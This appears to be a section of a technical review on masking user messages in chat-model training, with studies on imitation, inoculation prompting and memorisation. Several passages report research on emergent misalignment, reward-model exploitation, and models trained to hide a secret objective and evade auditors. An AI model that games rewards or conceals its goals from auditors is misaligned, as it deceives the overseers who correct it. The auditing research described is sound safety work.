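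*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the idea on user messages in a chat. The assistant in the paper writes a hidden draft, predicts the user's reply to it, and revises the draft if it predicts that the user will be dissatisfied. During training, the user's reply is the target for the prediction, so part of the loss trains the model to write what the user would write.

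The system solved 79.6% of math problems, compared with 74.1% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a comparison that isolated its effect, the prediction loss cut the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, while the quality of the work improved. The team limited the prediction loss to at most half the strength of the main training signal to keep it from dominating training. Another language model simulated all the users, and it may be easier to predict than people.

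In this system, predicting the user has a clear purpose and happens in a separate step that the user doesn't see. The case for training on user text is stronger here than when developers simply remove the mask, which gives the model no particular use for predicting users.

### Task scores and resemblance to users

The studies by Shi, Chatterjee and Ogundepo and their colleagues measure how well a model answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems, but not whether it has begun to talk like a user. If a model gained two points on a math test and also picked up its users' opinions or turns of phrase, the score would show only the math gain. A developer therefore can't learn from these studies whether masking, as protection against imitation, is worth a small loss in performance.

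*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) reports a comparison closer to this question. The team fine-tuned a model to play characters from short biographies, using either the full loss or a masked loss that covered only the character's final message. They then checked how often rare words from a biography appeared in the dialogue. Words from the main character's biography appeared in the other speaker's messages in 2.6% of dialogues with the full loss and 1.9% with the masked loss. But words from the other speaker's biography appeared in the main character's messages slightly more often with the masked loss, in 1.7% of dialogues against 1.3%. Masking therefore had small effects on copying from the context, and they went in opposite directions. The experiment did not test whether a model takes on the habits of the people in its training data.

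Diffusion language models offer more direct evidence that the choice of loss affects whether a model can write prompts. These models learn by restoring randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. During fine-tuning, developers usually hide tokens only in the reply. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that models learned to fill in missing parts of prompts when training also hid tokens there. A second round of training on replies alone preserved this ability, which suggests that leaving users' text out of the loss late in training doesn't undo what a model learned from it earlier. Some developers now include prompts in the loss. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model with about 8 billion weights whose developers did so throughout fine-tuning, over 12 passes through about 25 billion tokens.

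The direct test for an ordinary chat model is to end the prompt with the user tag and read what the model writes. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) ran this test on several models, including one fine-tuned only on assistant turns.

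## User text that is labelled but not masked

If a developer keeps the role tags but leaves out the loss mask, the model learns to write users' messages as well as the assistant's. This may seem harmless, because the tags show who wrote each message and the software only uses the model to write the assistant's messages.

### The argument from conditional distributions

A model trained on whole conversations learns one probability distribution for text that follows a user tag and another for text that follows an assistant tag. In a chat, every reply comes from the assistant distribution, so whatever the model has learned to write as a user stays unused. If this argument is right, masking the user text adds no protection, and the model gets any benefits of predicting that text without any downside.

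The weak premise is that learning to write as one speaker leaves the other speaker's text unchanged. A model with separate weights for each role would satisfy it, but chat models use the same weights for every role. Suppose the training software takes one small step to make a user message u more probable. The log probability of an assistant reply r then changes as well:

change in log p(r) ≈ η ∇log p(u) · ∇log p(r)

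Here η is the size of the step, and p(u) and p(r) are the probabilities of the two texts, each after its own tag. ∇ is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much each weight affects the log probability. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The total is zero if the two texts depend on the weights in unrelated ways, and positive if the same changes make both texts more likely. A rude user message and a rude reply share much of their wording, so the total is probably positive for a model that has only just begun training with role tags.

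Training on polite assistant replies at the same time makes users' rudeness less likely to spread to the assistant. With enough of these replies, a model could learn to be rude only after the user tag. But no training set has replies for every situation, and users' habits are most likely to spread to the assistant in the situations it lacks.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on chats in which only the users' messages contain harmful text, masking those messages for one copy but not the other, and compare how the two behave as assistants. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of labels.

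### Good and bad labels

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models (124 million weights) on 3.3 billion tokens from a public text collection. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The loss covered both kinds of sentence, so the models also learned to write the toxic ones. To test the models, the team started each new text with the good token.

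The labelled model's texts had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. Labelling also reduced toxicity more than removing the most toxic documents before training did. The labelled model was slightly better than the unlabelled one at predicting the last word of a passage, so labelling had not weakened its language skills.

The toxic text could still influence the model's output. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out offensive text, toxicity kept rising over ten rounds, although it stayed well below the ordinary model's. Labelling also worked better when it began at the start of training. In a version of the experiment targeting personal information, such as email addresses, labelling throughout training scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best method introduced halfway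 through. Role tags are usually added even later, in fine-tuning, after the model has read most of its text without them.

Weeks and colleagues tested a similar defense, control tokens, on their small chatbots. They put a "toxic" or "clean" token before each training example, and the clean token before each input during testing. The table shows how often the chatbots gave toxic replies to abusive inputs after training in which 30% of conversations contained abuse. For the disguised abuse, an attacker swapped words for synonyms to get past a toxicity classifier.

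| Chatbot | Abuse in training | Toxic replies without labels | Toxic replies with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | plain | 60.5% | 6.6% |
| BlenderBot | plain | 40.1% | 2.1% |
| BART | disguised | 56.8% | 33.5% |
| BlenderBot | disguised | 33.8% | 16.4% |

The labels worked less well against disguised abuse because the classifier marked many abusive messages as clean. Role tags don't have this problem, since the software knows who sent each message. But they are less precise than good or bad tokens, which mark exactly the property the developer wants to contain. A user tag comes before polite and abusive messages alike, so the model can learn from it only that abuse is more common after user tags than after assistant tags.

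### Reliable and unreliable sources

Users also make factual claims, many of them wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a tag affects how far a model relies on the claims that follow it. They took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced most of the names with random strings, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions and answers about these people. Separate training examples defined many of the strings, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did.

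In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, some under each tag. It then answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had followed the reliable tag. The loss on the definitions was nearly identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to write both kinds about equally well but used the reliable kind more when answering questions. This gives some support to the argument from conditional distributions, since a model can learn to produce a text without fully relying on it elsewhere.

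The separation was only partial. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant. In the first round, false definitions under the unreliable tag made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definitions, so the model had absorbed some of the false information despite the tag. When asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better with definitions under a new tag than with those under the reliable one, and the team could not explain why.

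The gap between the tags grew as they indicated more reliably whether a definition was true. Users write both true and false things, so a user tag is a poor indicator of truth and would probably do less than these artificial tags to stop a model from learning a false claim.

### Explaining bad examples away

A label can be more effective at keeping a habit from spreading if it describes the habit. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated requests, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, the team added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples. When they tested this model without the prompt, it never answered in Spanish.

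The method also works on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave more widely. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. A prompt that described code with subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors and a meaningless string of characters did not.

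Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt that fits the bad examples makes them less surprising, so training changes the model less. The prompt leads the model to give the tokens of a bad example a higher probability p, which reduces the push of 1 − p that each token adds to training. Another team's paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this explanation. The team trained a model on playful, brief answers with a prompt that asked for brevity. When tested without the prompt, the model was almost as playful as one trained in the ordinary way, but had picked up almost none of the brevity. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training also suppressed it more afterwards.

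Training can give an arbitrary label the same effect. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to speak Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples kept Spanish out of the model's default behavior about as well as adding an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. Adding "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping out capitals.

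Role tags may work in a similar way. If a model already gives a high probability to typing errors and insults after a user tag, training on more of them should change the model little. But a newly added special token starts out as meaningless as the string that failed to limit the effects of the insecure code, and the model has to learn what usually follows it.

### How contained habits come back

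Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a habit tied to one prompt in training can return when a later prompt merely resembles it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with that prompt, the resulting models gave their name as Hitler in close to 100% of answers. Without it, seven of the ten models gave that name in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without the prompt. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the name in a substantial share of answers, even though it means the opposite of the training prompt.

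The same team found that a model can tie a behavior to a context that nobody chose as a label. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the model was safe. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3%.

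These results weaken the argument from conditional distributions, because wording that resembles a label, or the text that usually surrounds it, can have the same effect as the label itself. An assistant's reply nearly always comes just after a user's message, so the model usually has user text in its context when it generates a reply.

What a model learns from user text may also be especially hard to contain because the model did not write that text. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. When they put the same prompt before unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In related tests on two other models, the effect grew as the training text became less probable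 to the model. Users' messages are harder to predict than replies.

*The Piggyback Hypothesis* proposes that habits spread because fine-tuning specifies what a model should write but not which part of the context should trigger it. The model may therefore link a habit to the opening text that all its training examples share. The team fine-tuned a model on bad behavior in one domain while discouraging this link. The model learned the behavior, scoring only 27.7 for alignment in that domain, but it scored 85.6 on general questions. A habit learned from users' messages might become linked to the user tag, as the argument from conditional distributions requires. But it might also become linked to the opening of the whole conversation, which comes before the assistant's replies too.

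### Labels that name the speaker

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned base models on insecure code and measured how often the models gave misaligned answers under different speaker names. The rate was 58.2% when the chat template called the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but 5.6% when it called them "User_1" and "User_2". It's unclear from the slides reporting this result whether the team changed the names in training, testing or both. The result therefore shows that the word "Assistant" matters, but not that a habit learned under one name is limited to that name.

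*Story Imprinting* (2026) examines whether an assistant picks up the habits of characters in fiction. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open chat model, on 8,000 short stories about people talking to each other. In half the stories, a helpful character had a quirk, such as bringing up bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a character asking for help had a different quirk, such as bringing up crows. The team also swapped the quirks and repeated the experiment. In ordinary chats after training, the model showed the helper's quirk about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%.

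Help-seekers are in the same position as a chatbot's users, so the model had picked up a habit from a user-like character even though the stories made clear which character was which. A character's manner seemed to matter more than its role. When the rival character was a dismissive helper, the model showed that character's quirk only about 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the polite helper's quirk. If real conversations work the same way, polite users would influence the assistant more than rude ones.

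A model can pick up a habit that is rare in its training data. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. When users insulted this model, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, but never when they stayed polite.

The stories partly fit the argument from conditional distributions. A system prompt that made the model dismissive brought out the dismissive character's quirk, so the model had learned both quirks and mostly used the one that suited its current persona. But the stories did not test role tags, because each one was a single assistant message and both characters' words followed the assistant tag. Separate tags might have kept the quirks further apart.

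Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a trait of the assistant can affect how a model predicts the user's text, even when real role tags separate the two. In Nguyen's prompts, a user writes that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task, and the message breaks off just before the result. Most base models treated the coin as fair. A 14-billion-weight chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave about an 83% probability to the result that led to the harmless task, although the next word was the user's.

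Fine-tuning on the assistant's messages alone could reverse this preference. Nguyen tested versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model that other researchers had trained to answer ordinary requests with bad advice. The original model slightly favored the harmless task, but the versions trained on bad advice about extreme sports or investments gave it a probability of only about 42% or 43%.

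Swapping u and r doesn't change the formula for the effect of a training step. So if training on an assistant message changes the probability of a user message, an equal step on the user message changes the probability of the assistant message by about the same amount. This holds only for small steps from the same weights, and real training takes many steps. Nguyen's result therefore makes it plausible that unmasked user text affects replies, but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

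### Conversations in pretraining data

Pretraining normally has no mask, and its data can include published chat logs, conversations that people share on the web, or chat data that a developer mixes in. Even a developer who masks users' messages in fine-tuning may therefore have already trained the model to write similar messages.

Real chat logs can teach a model to write as a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a model trained on such logs to play the user in tests of assistants. For each conversation, the team produced a short description of what the user wanted. The model then learned to write the user's first message, respond to the assistant's replies and end the conversation. A model pretrained on similar logs also learns to predict the users' messages, although that is not its purpose.

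Conversations in ordinary web text lack uniform role tags. A developer could add labels before pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did for toxicity, but would first have to find the conversations and work out who was speaking.

One experiment in *Story Imprinting* resembles this situation. The team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories as plain documents, without a chat template. They then prompted it with sample dialogues to act as either a helpful assistant or a dismissive, sarcastic one. Each persona tended to show the quirks of the story characters it resembled, even though the model had never seen those characters under an assistant tag.

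## What masked models still know about users

A researcher can see what a masked model is able to write as a user by ending its input with a user tag and letting it continue. This is easy with an open model, because anyone who runs it can edit the chat template. Companies that host closed models add the tags themselves, and customers can't edit them.

A user message generated by the model may show a general ability to write as users do, which the model could learn from forum threads or chat logs in its pretraining data. It may also repeat a particular prompt from the training set, or contain information that the developer trained the assistant to withhold. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a model that recites a training prompt word for word may be unable to write a sensible reaction to the answer it has just given.

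### Reacting to an answer

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* tested 11 open models: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model first answered a benchmark question. The researchers then added a user tag after the answer and had the same model write the next message. Another language model judged whether the new message was a genuine follow-up, meaning it referred to, reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. This judge agreed with human reviewers in 90.5% of cases.

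The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random according to the probabilities the model gives them.

| Model | Math problems solved | Genuine follow-ups, greedy | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
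| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The largest Qwen model solved nearly every problem but almost never wrote a plausible follow-up under greedy decoding. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote no plausible follow-ups under greedy decoding, but 22% were plausible at temperature 1. It therefore assigned some probability to sensible user messages, but other text was always more probable. Larger models were much better at math but not reliably better at writing follow-ups.

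The typical failures differed between model families. Under greedy decoding, the Qwen models repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases and wrote a fragment or nothing in another 16.6%. The gpt-oss models mostly carried on as the assistant, copying or rephrasing the answer in 70.2% of cases. After one arithmetic problem, gpt-oss-120b opened its analysis channel under the user tag and checked whether the answer had the required format. GLM-4.7 most often wrote an assistant's planning notes, but it rarely did better. For example, after writing a short and a long cover letter, it wrote the user message "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

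The Qwen models' behavior suggests that they associate the user tag with the first message of a conversation, which would make sense if their developers had trained them mainly on single questions and answers. But the team had no access to the training data, and it isn't known whether the developers masked user messages. The comparison therefore shows what these models write as users, but not how masking affected it.

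On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge counted between 17% and 21% of gpt-oss's greedy messages as genuine. These figures are probably too high. One message the judge accepted continued the assistant's reasoning, in the analysis channel, about whether a molecule was chiral. It built on the answer, but no user would have written it.

When the team cut off the end of each answer to the math problems, GLM-4.7's rate of genuine follow-ups, such as "Complete your answer," rose from 1% to 55%. gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from zero to 24%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero. It is easy to think of a reply to an obviously unfinished answer, so a model that fails to write as a user after a complete answer may still be able to do so in easier cases.

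The team also fine-tuned a 2-billion-weight Qwen model on about 5,000 examples of conversations about math problems, computing the loss only on the assistant's messages. Its rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on a test of instruction following and from 2% to 46% on the science questions. In real conversations about health, where the model was already much better, the rate rose from 36.7% to 54.4%. Masked training made the model much better at writing user messages, even though it had never practiced writing them. One likely reason is that learning to reply also changes how a model processes users' messages.

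This training reduced the share of math problems the model solved from 62.9% to 40.3%, and some of the new follow-ups may appear only because the model lost its habit of repeating the question. A version trained by reinforcement learning on the quality of whole conversations kept its math ability, but its follow-up rates on the same two tests rose only to 10% and 9%.

### Predicting what real users wrote

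A model can write plausible user messages and still be bad at predicting the ones that people actually send. Researchers measure prediction with perplexity, which they calculate from the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the users' messages, and the sum runs over those tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the perplexity is 21.5 for the user's "Tell me jokes" and 1.8 for the assistant's reply, including its end marker.

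*Flipping the Dialogue* trained models called UserLM to write the user's side of conversations. The training started from Llama base models and used about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The researchers measured perplexity on messages from other WildChat users and from PRISM, a separate collection. The table shows the results when the models had no description of what the user wanted.

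| Model | Perplexity on WildChat | Perplexity on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base model | 37.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 26.1 | 35.0 |
| UserLM-1b | 8.3 | 18.6 |

Training on user messages made by far the largest difference. On a geometric average, UserLM-8b gave the tokens in WildChat users' messages nearly five times the probability that the assistant model did. The ratio was 2.7 on PRISM, so some of the gain came from features peculiar to WildChat. But even on PRISM, the assistant model had clearly missed much of what could be learned about users.

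Meta left prompts out of the loss when it fine-tuned the Llama 3 family, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), yet the assistant models still predicted users better than the base models did. The simplest explanation is that the assistant models had learned the format. A model trained on many tagged conversations has learned that a user tag comes before a request to a chatbot, while a base model may treat the tag as meaningless. Familiarity with the format also helps the assistant model predict later user messages, which follow long chatbot replies like those it was trained on.

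The two base models provide some evidence for this explanation. Larger models normally predict text better, but on WildChat the 8-billion-weight base model had a perplexity of 98.3, compared with 37.7 for the 1-billion-weight model. This gap probably comes from how the two models handled an unfamiliar format, not from how much they had learned about the way people write, although the team didn't report how they formatted the base models' input. The fall from 98.3 to 26.2 is therefore weak evidence that masked training taught the Llama assistant anything specific about its users.

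Base models were nevertheless better starting points for training a user model. Starting from the 8-billion-weight assistant gave a perplexity of 27.3 on PRISM, while starting from the base model gave at most 14.9, with or without a description of the user's goal. The larger assistant was also a worse starting point than the smaller one, which gave 18.5. Any model can learn the format quickly from a million training examples, so an assistant's familiarity with it soon matters little. Training must also undo patterns the assistant has already learned. The team suspects that the synthetic data used to train assistants is very different from what users write.

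These habits are easy to see when an assistant is told to play a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer to its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. A detector of AI-written text gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3% chance of being written by a human, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 90% for real users' messages. A user model that the team trained from the assistant version of Llama scored only 57%.

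### Training prompts that come back

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models can reproduce prompts despite masking, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents as a way to keep a model from memorizing them. They studied OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the opening of an empty conversation, up to the user tag, and collected a million of its outputs. They then looked for the closest match to each output among OLMo 2's 939,000 fine-tuning examples.

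The team compared texts using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The dot product of two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical lists. The team counted a text as memorized if it scored at least 0.95 against a training example. They also tried a conventional measure based on how many characters one would have to change to turn one text into the other, but found almost no memorized texts that way. They estimate that the conventional measure missed at least nine out of ten. They chart the spread of scores rather than give a single rate of memorization.

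One pair shows why the two measures disagree. OLMo 2 wrote an arithmetic question that exactly matched one in the training data, with the same explanation and correct answer, 5184. Only the wrong options and a few words around the question differed. The embedding score was 0.986, but the character score was 0.699, below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

The embedding measure also counts loose matches as memorized. In another such pair, the model's problem was about a girl who had been 54 inches tall and had a brother, while in the training example she had been 55 inches tall and had a sister. A model could write such a problem if it had learned a type of exercise from many examples without remembering any one of them. To distinguish this from memorization, the team would have needed to compare the model's texts with similar exercises that were not in its training data.

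The user tag brought the model's output closer to its fine-tuning data. In samples of 1,000 texts, the average best score was 0.892 when the input included the tag and 0.857 when it contained only the marker for the start of a text. After filtering, the team used about 930,000 generated texts to fine-tune the smaller OLMo 2 base model, which then solved 78% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 74% after training on the original data. It did worse at following instructions, scoring 50% instead of 66%. These results suggest that models that are poor at reacting to an answer may still be good at writing the request that opens a conversation.

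Barbero and colleagues conclude that models can memorize text even when a mask keeps it out of the loss, but OLMo 2 is a poor test of this claim. They describe masking as the usual practice in fine-tuning but don't document the settings that OLMo 2's developers used. The model could also have learned the prompts earlier, during mid-training, when the developers trained it on a smaller, more selective collection after pretraining on general text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this collection included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a set of tasks written as instructions. Mid-training normally has no mask. Barbero and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to reproduce fine-tuning examples if similar ones had appeared in the earlier stages.

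*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning data was reused in mid-training. Of the 100 billion mid-training tokens, 1.1 billion came from a fine-tuning set called Tulu 3 and 5 billion from FLAN.

A second experiment, with the model Open-Reasoner-Zero, avoids some of this uncertainty. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on math questions, starting directly from a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights. This training rewards the model for correct answers and never trains it to predict the questions. When Barbero and colleagues gave the model the opening of its template, it still reproduced some of the training questions exactly, including one about dividing polynomials, and then solved them.

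The base model might have read these questions during pretraining, so the team compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many had become more probable, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A question's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 50-token question becomes a million times more probable if each token becomes only 32% more probable.

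The increase shows that training can make questions more probable even when it rewards only the answers. The team measured only questions from the training set, so the increase doesn't show that the model memorized them during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to expect a math problem at that point in the template, which would also have raised the probability of problems it had never seen.

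Barbero and colleagues speculate that the mechanism is the same product of gradients that links training on user text to the assistant's replies. If this product is positive for a question and its answer, training on the answer also makes the question more probable. But the product can be negative, and probably was when Chatterjee and colleagues saw prompts become less probable after fine-tuning on replies alone.

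Both experiments used public training sets made up largely of exercises. A commercial model trained on private chats might repeat users' messages less often, because those messages vary more than exercises do. It could also repeat them more often if many users send nearly the same message.

### What the assistant withholds

Researchers also use the user tag to look for things that a model won't disclose as the assistant. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group trained a model with a secret flaw and four other groups tried to find it. The first group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five. Finally, they trained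 it never to admit why it behaved this way.

Three of the four groups identified the problem, and all three had access to the training data. In a separate study of auditing methods, the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation. When writing as the user, it was less likely to keep the secret, and in one conversation it eventually asked directly about the cause of the assistant's behavior. Anthropic explains that training had taught the model what to conceal as the assistant but had not prepared it to write as the user.

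The method rarely worked. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the original rates. Only 1.2% of the user messages revealed information about the errors, compared with 11.4% of texts in which the model continued a third-person description of the assistant's strange behavior. The rate was 2.4% with an empty prompt, so adding the user tag did not make the model more likely to reveal the information. The experiment shows that a model can disclose in one role what it conceals in another. But it is not evidence that the model had learned anything from users, because the secret came from documents it had trained on directly.

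In their own version of the experiment, based on Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that training a model to hide its objective could also make it hide the objective when writing user messages. Before this training, the user messages it wrote often gave useful clues. In one, the user complained about unnecessary decimal places and mentioned studies that had found this habit in AI models. After the training, the user message in the same conversation was "What is your purpose? What are you trying to accomplish?" The rate at which user messages revealed the objective fell almost to zero, although the training had compared pairs of assistant replies and favored those that hid it.

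A larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), produced more direct evidence that a masked model can learn about its users. The researchers trained 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate each one. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. Letting it request user messages didn't help, partly because the agent used such tools poorly. When a second model wrote a variety of prompts for the agent and collected the user messages that followed, the success rate rose to 53.2%. This gain came mostly from models trained on documents describing their behavior. It was modest for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had stronger training in concealment.

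One of the hidden behaviors was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. On a model trained on example conversations, it succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts when it could see a collection of user messages the model had written. These included messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in the training data did, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

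When the team taught the model this behavior, they computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. The model still learned what sort of person tended to be on the other side of the conversation, and it reproduced that person under the user tag. A second round of training, meant to prevent confessions, also used example conversations, and the paper doesn't specify whether the team applied the same mask there. If they didn't, the model could have learned to write these users directly.

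### When the assistant quotes the user

A masked model may also learn about users from the assistant's own messages, which the mask doesn't cover. A reply that praises an Anthropic researcher's work, for example, may well mention Anthropic. The commenter on Marks's post who worried about quotation gave the example of an assistant that restates a request to prove a mathematical conjecture before planning its response. Reasoning models often restate requests, and developers usually train on the reasoning as well as the visible answer.

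Training on exact quotations of users probably teaches a model less about them than training on their original messages would. Suppose the assistant begins its reply by quoting the user's words "Tell me jokes". In the user's message, the model gave these words probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05. In the quotation, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.97 and 0.98, because the model can copy the words from the message. Since each token pushes on the model with a strength of 1 − p, the total push would be 2.83 for the original words without a mask, but only 0.45 for the quotation. Most of the 0.45 comes from the first word, where the model has to predict that the assistant will start quoting.

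The remaining training signal also mainly rewards copying, as the commenter suspected. The model may still retain some of the wording, especially if the same request appears in many training conversations.

The model can't always copy a quotation from the user's message, though. If the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input limit, it may remove the user's message but keep a later reply that quotes it. The model then has to predict the quotation as it would any other text, and training on it changes the model's weights much more. Similarly, when a reply paraphrases the user by saying that they seem anxious about an exam, the model can't copy those words from the user's message, and training on them may teach it what its users tend to worry about.

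A developer could search the replies for passages that match the user's message and mask those too. Exact quotations would be easy to find, but masking them would deprive the model of practice in quoting accurately, which matters when someone asks it to correct a sentence or discuss a line of code. The search would also miss paraphrases, from which the model may learn more than it does from quotations.

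## User influence through RLHF

Role tags and the loss mask determine whose words a model learns to imitate. In RLHF, the model writes replies, people judge them, and training makes the preferred replies more likely. A developer can exclude every user message from imitation and still train the model on what users want, because users' preferences affect the weights through scores given to the model's own replies.

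### Why only the reply appears in the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply y to a prompt x, and the reward r(x, y) is a number that says how good the reply was. Training changes the weights to raise the average reward. The direction of that change is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training):

policy gradient = average of r(x, y) · Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

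The average is over sampled prompts and replies, and the sum is over the tokens of each reply. A high reward raises the probability of every token in the reply.

The formula has no term for the probability of the prompt, and Lambert derives the reason. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of each token the model writes. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The prompt's probability depends on the developer's dataset, not on the model's weights, so the gradient of its term is zero. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages count as the environment's response to the model, and the gradients of their terms are zero for the same reason. Lambert's sample code multiplies the log probabilities by a "completion mask", which leaves only those of the reply.

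In SFT, a developer could reasonably include the user's text in the loss. In RLHF, leaving it out follows from the goal of raising the reward, because the model does not write the prompt and so cannot raise the reward by changing it.

Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for several replies to the same prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Suppose the model answers "Tell me jokes" once with "I refuse" and once with a joke, and the rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. Training makes the refusal less likely and the joke more likely. Imitation, by contrast, can only make its target text more likely.

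The prompt still affects what the model learns, because every probability in the sum is conditional on it. For example, the model learns to joke when someone asks for jokes. Changing the shared weights can also change the probability of prompts as a side effect, as it did for the math questions that Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced.

### Why the prompt cancels in preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

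loss = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) + log p_ref(y⁻ | x)])

p_ref is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this training, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the model and that copy. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does.

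If a developer forgets the mask, the loss uses the log probability of the whole conversation, log p(x) + log p(y | x). The prompt term, log p(x), is the same for both replies, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one conversation's log probability from the other's. The table shows this for the "Tell me jokes" example, with an invented log probability for the joke.

| Reply | Log probability of the prompt | Log probability of the reply | Sum |
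|---|---|---|---|
| A joke (preferred) | −9.21 | −6.00 | −15.21 |
| "I refuse" (rejected) | −9.21 | −1.83 | −11.04 |
| Difference | 0 | −4.17 | −4.17 |

The frozen copy's terms cancel in the same way, so masking the prompt changes neither the loss nor its gradient.

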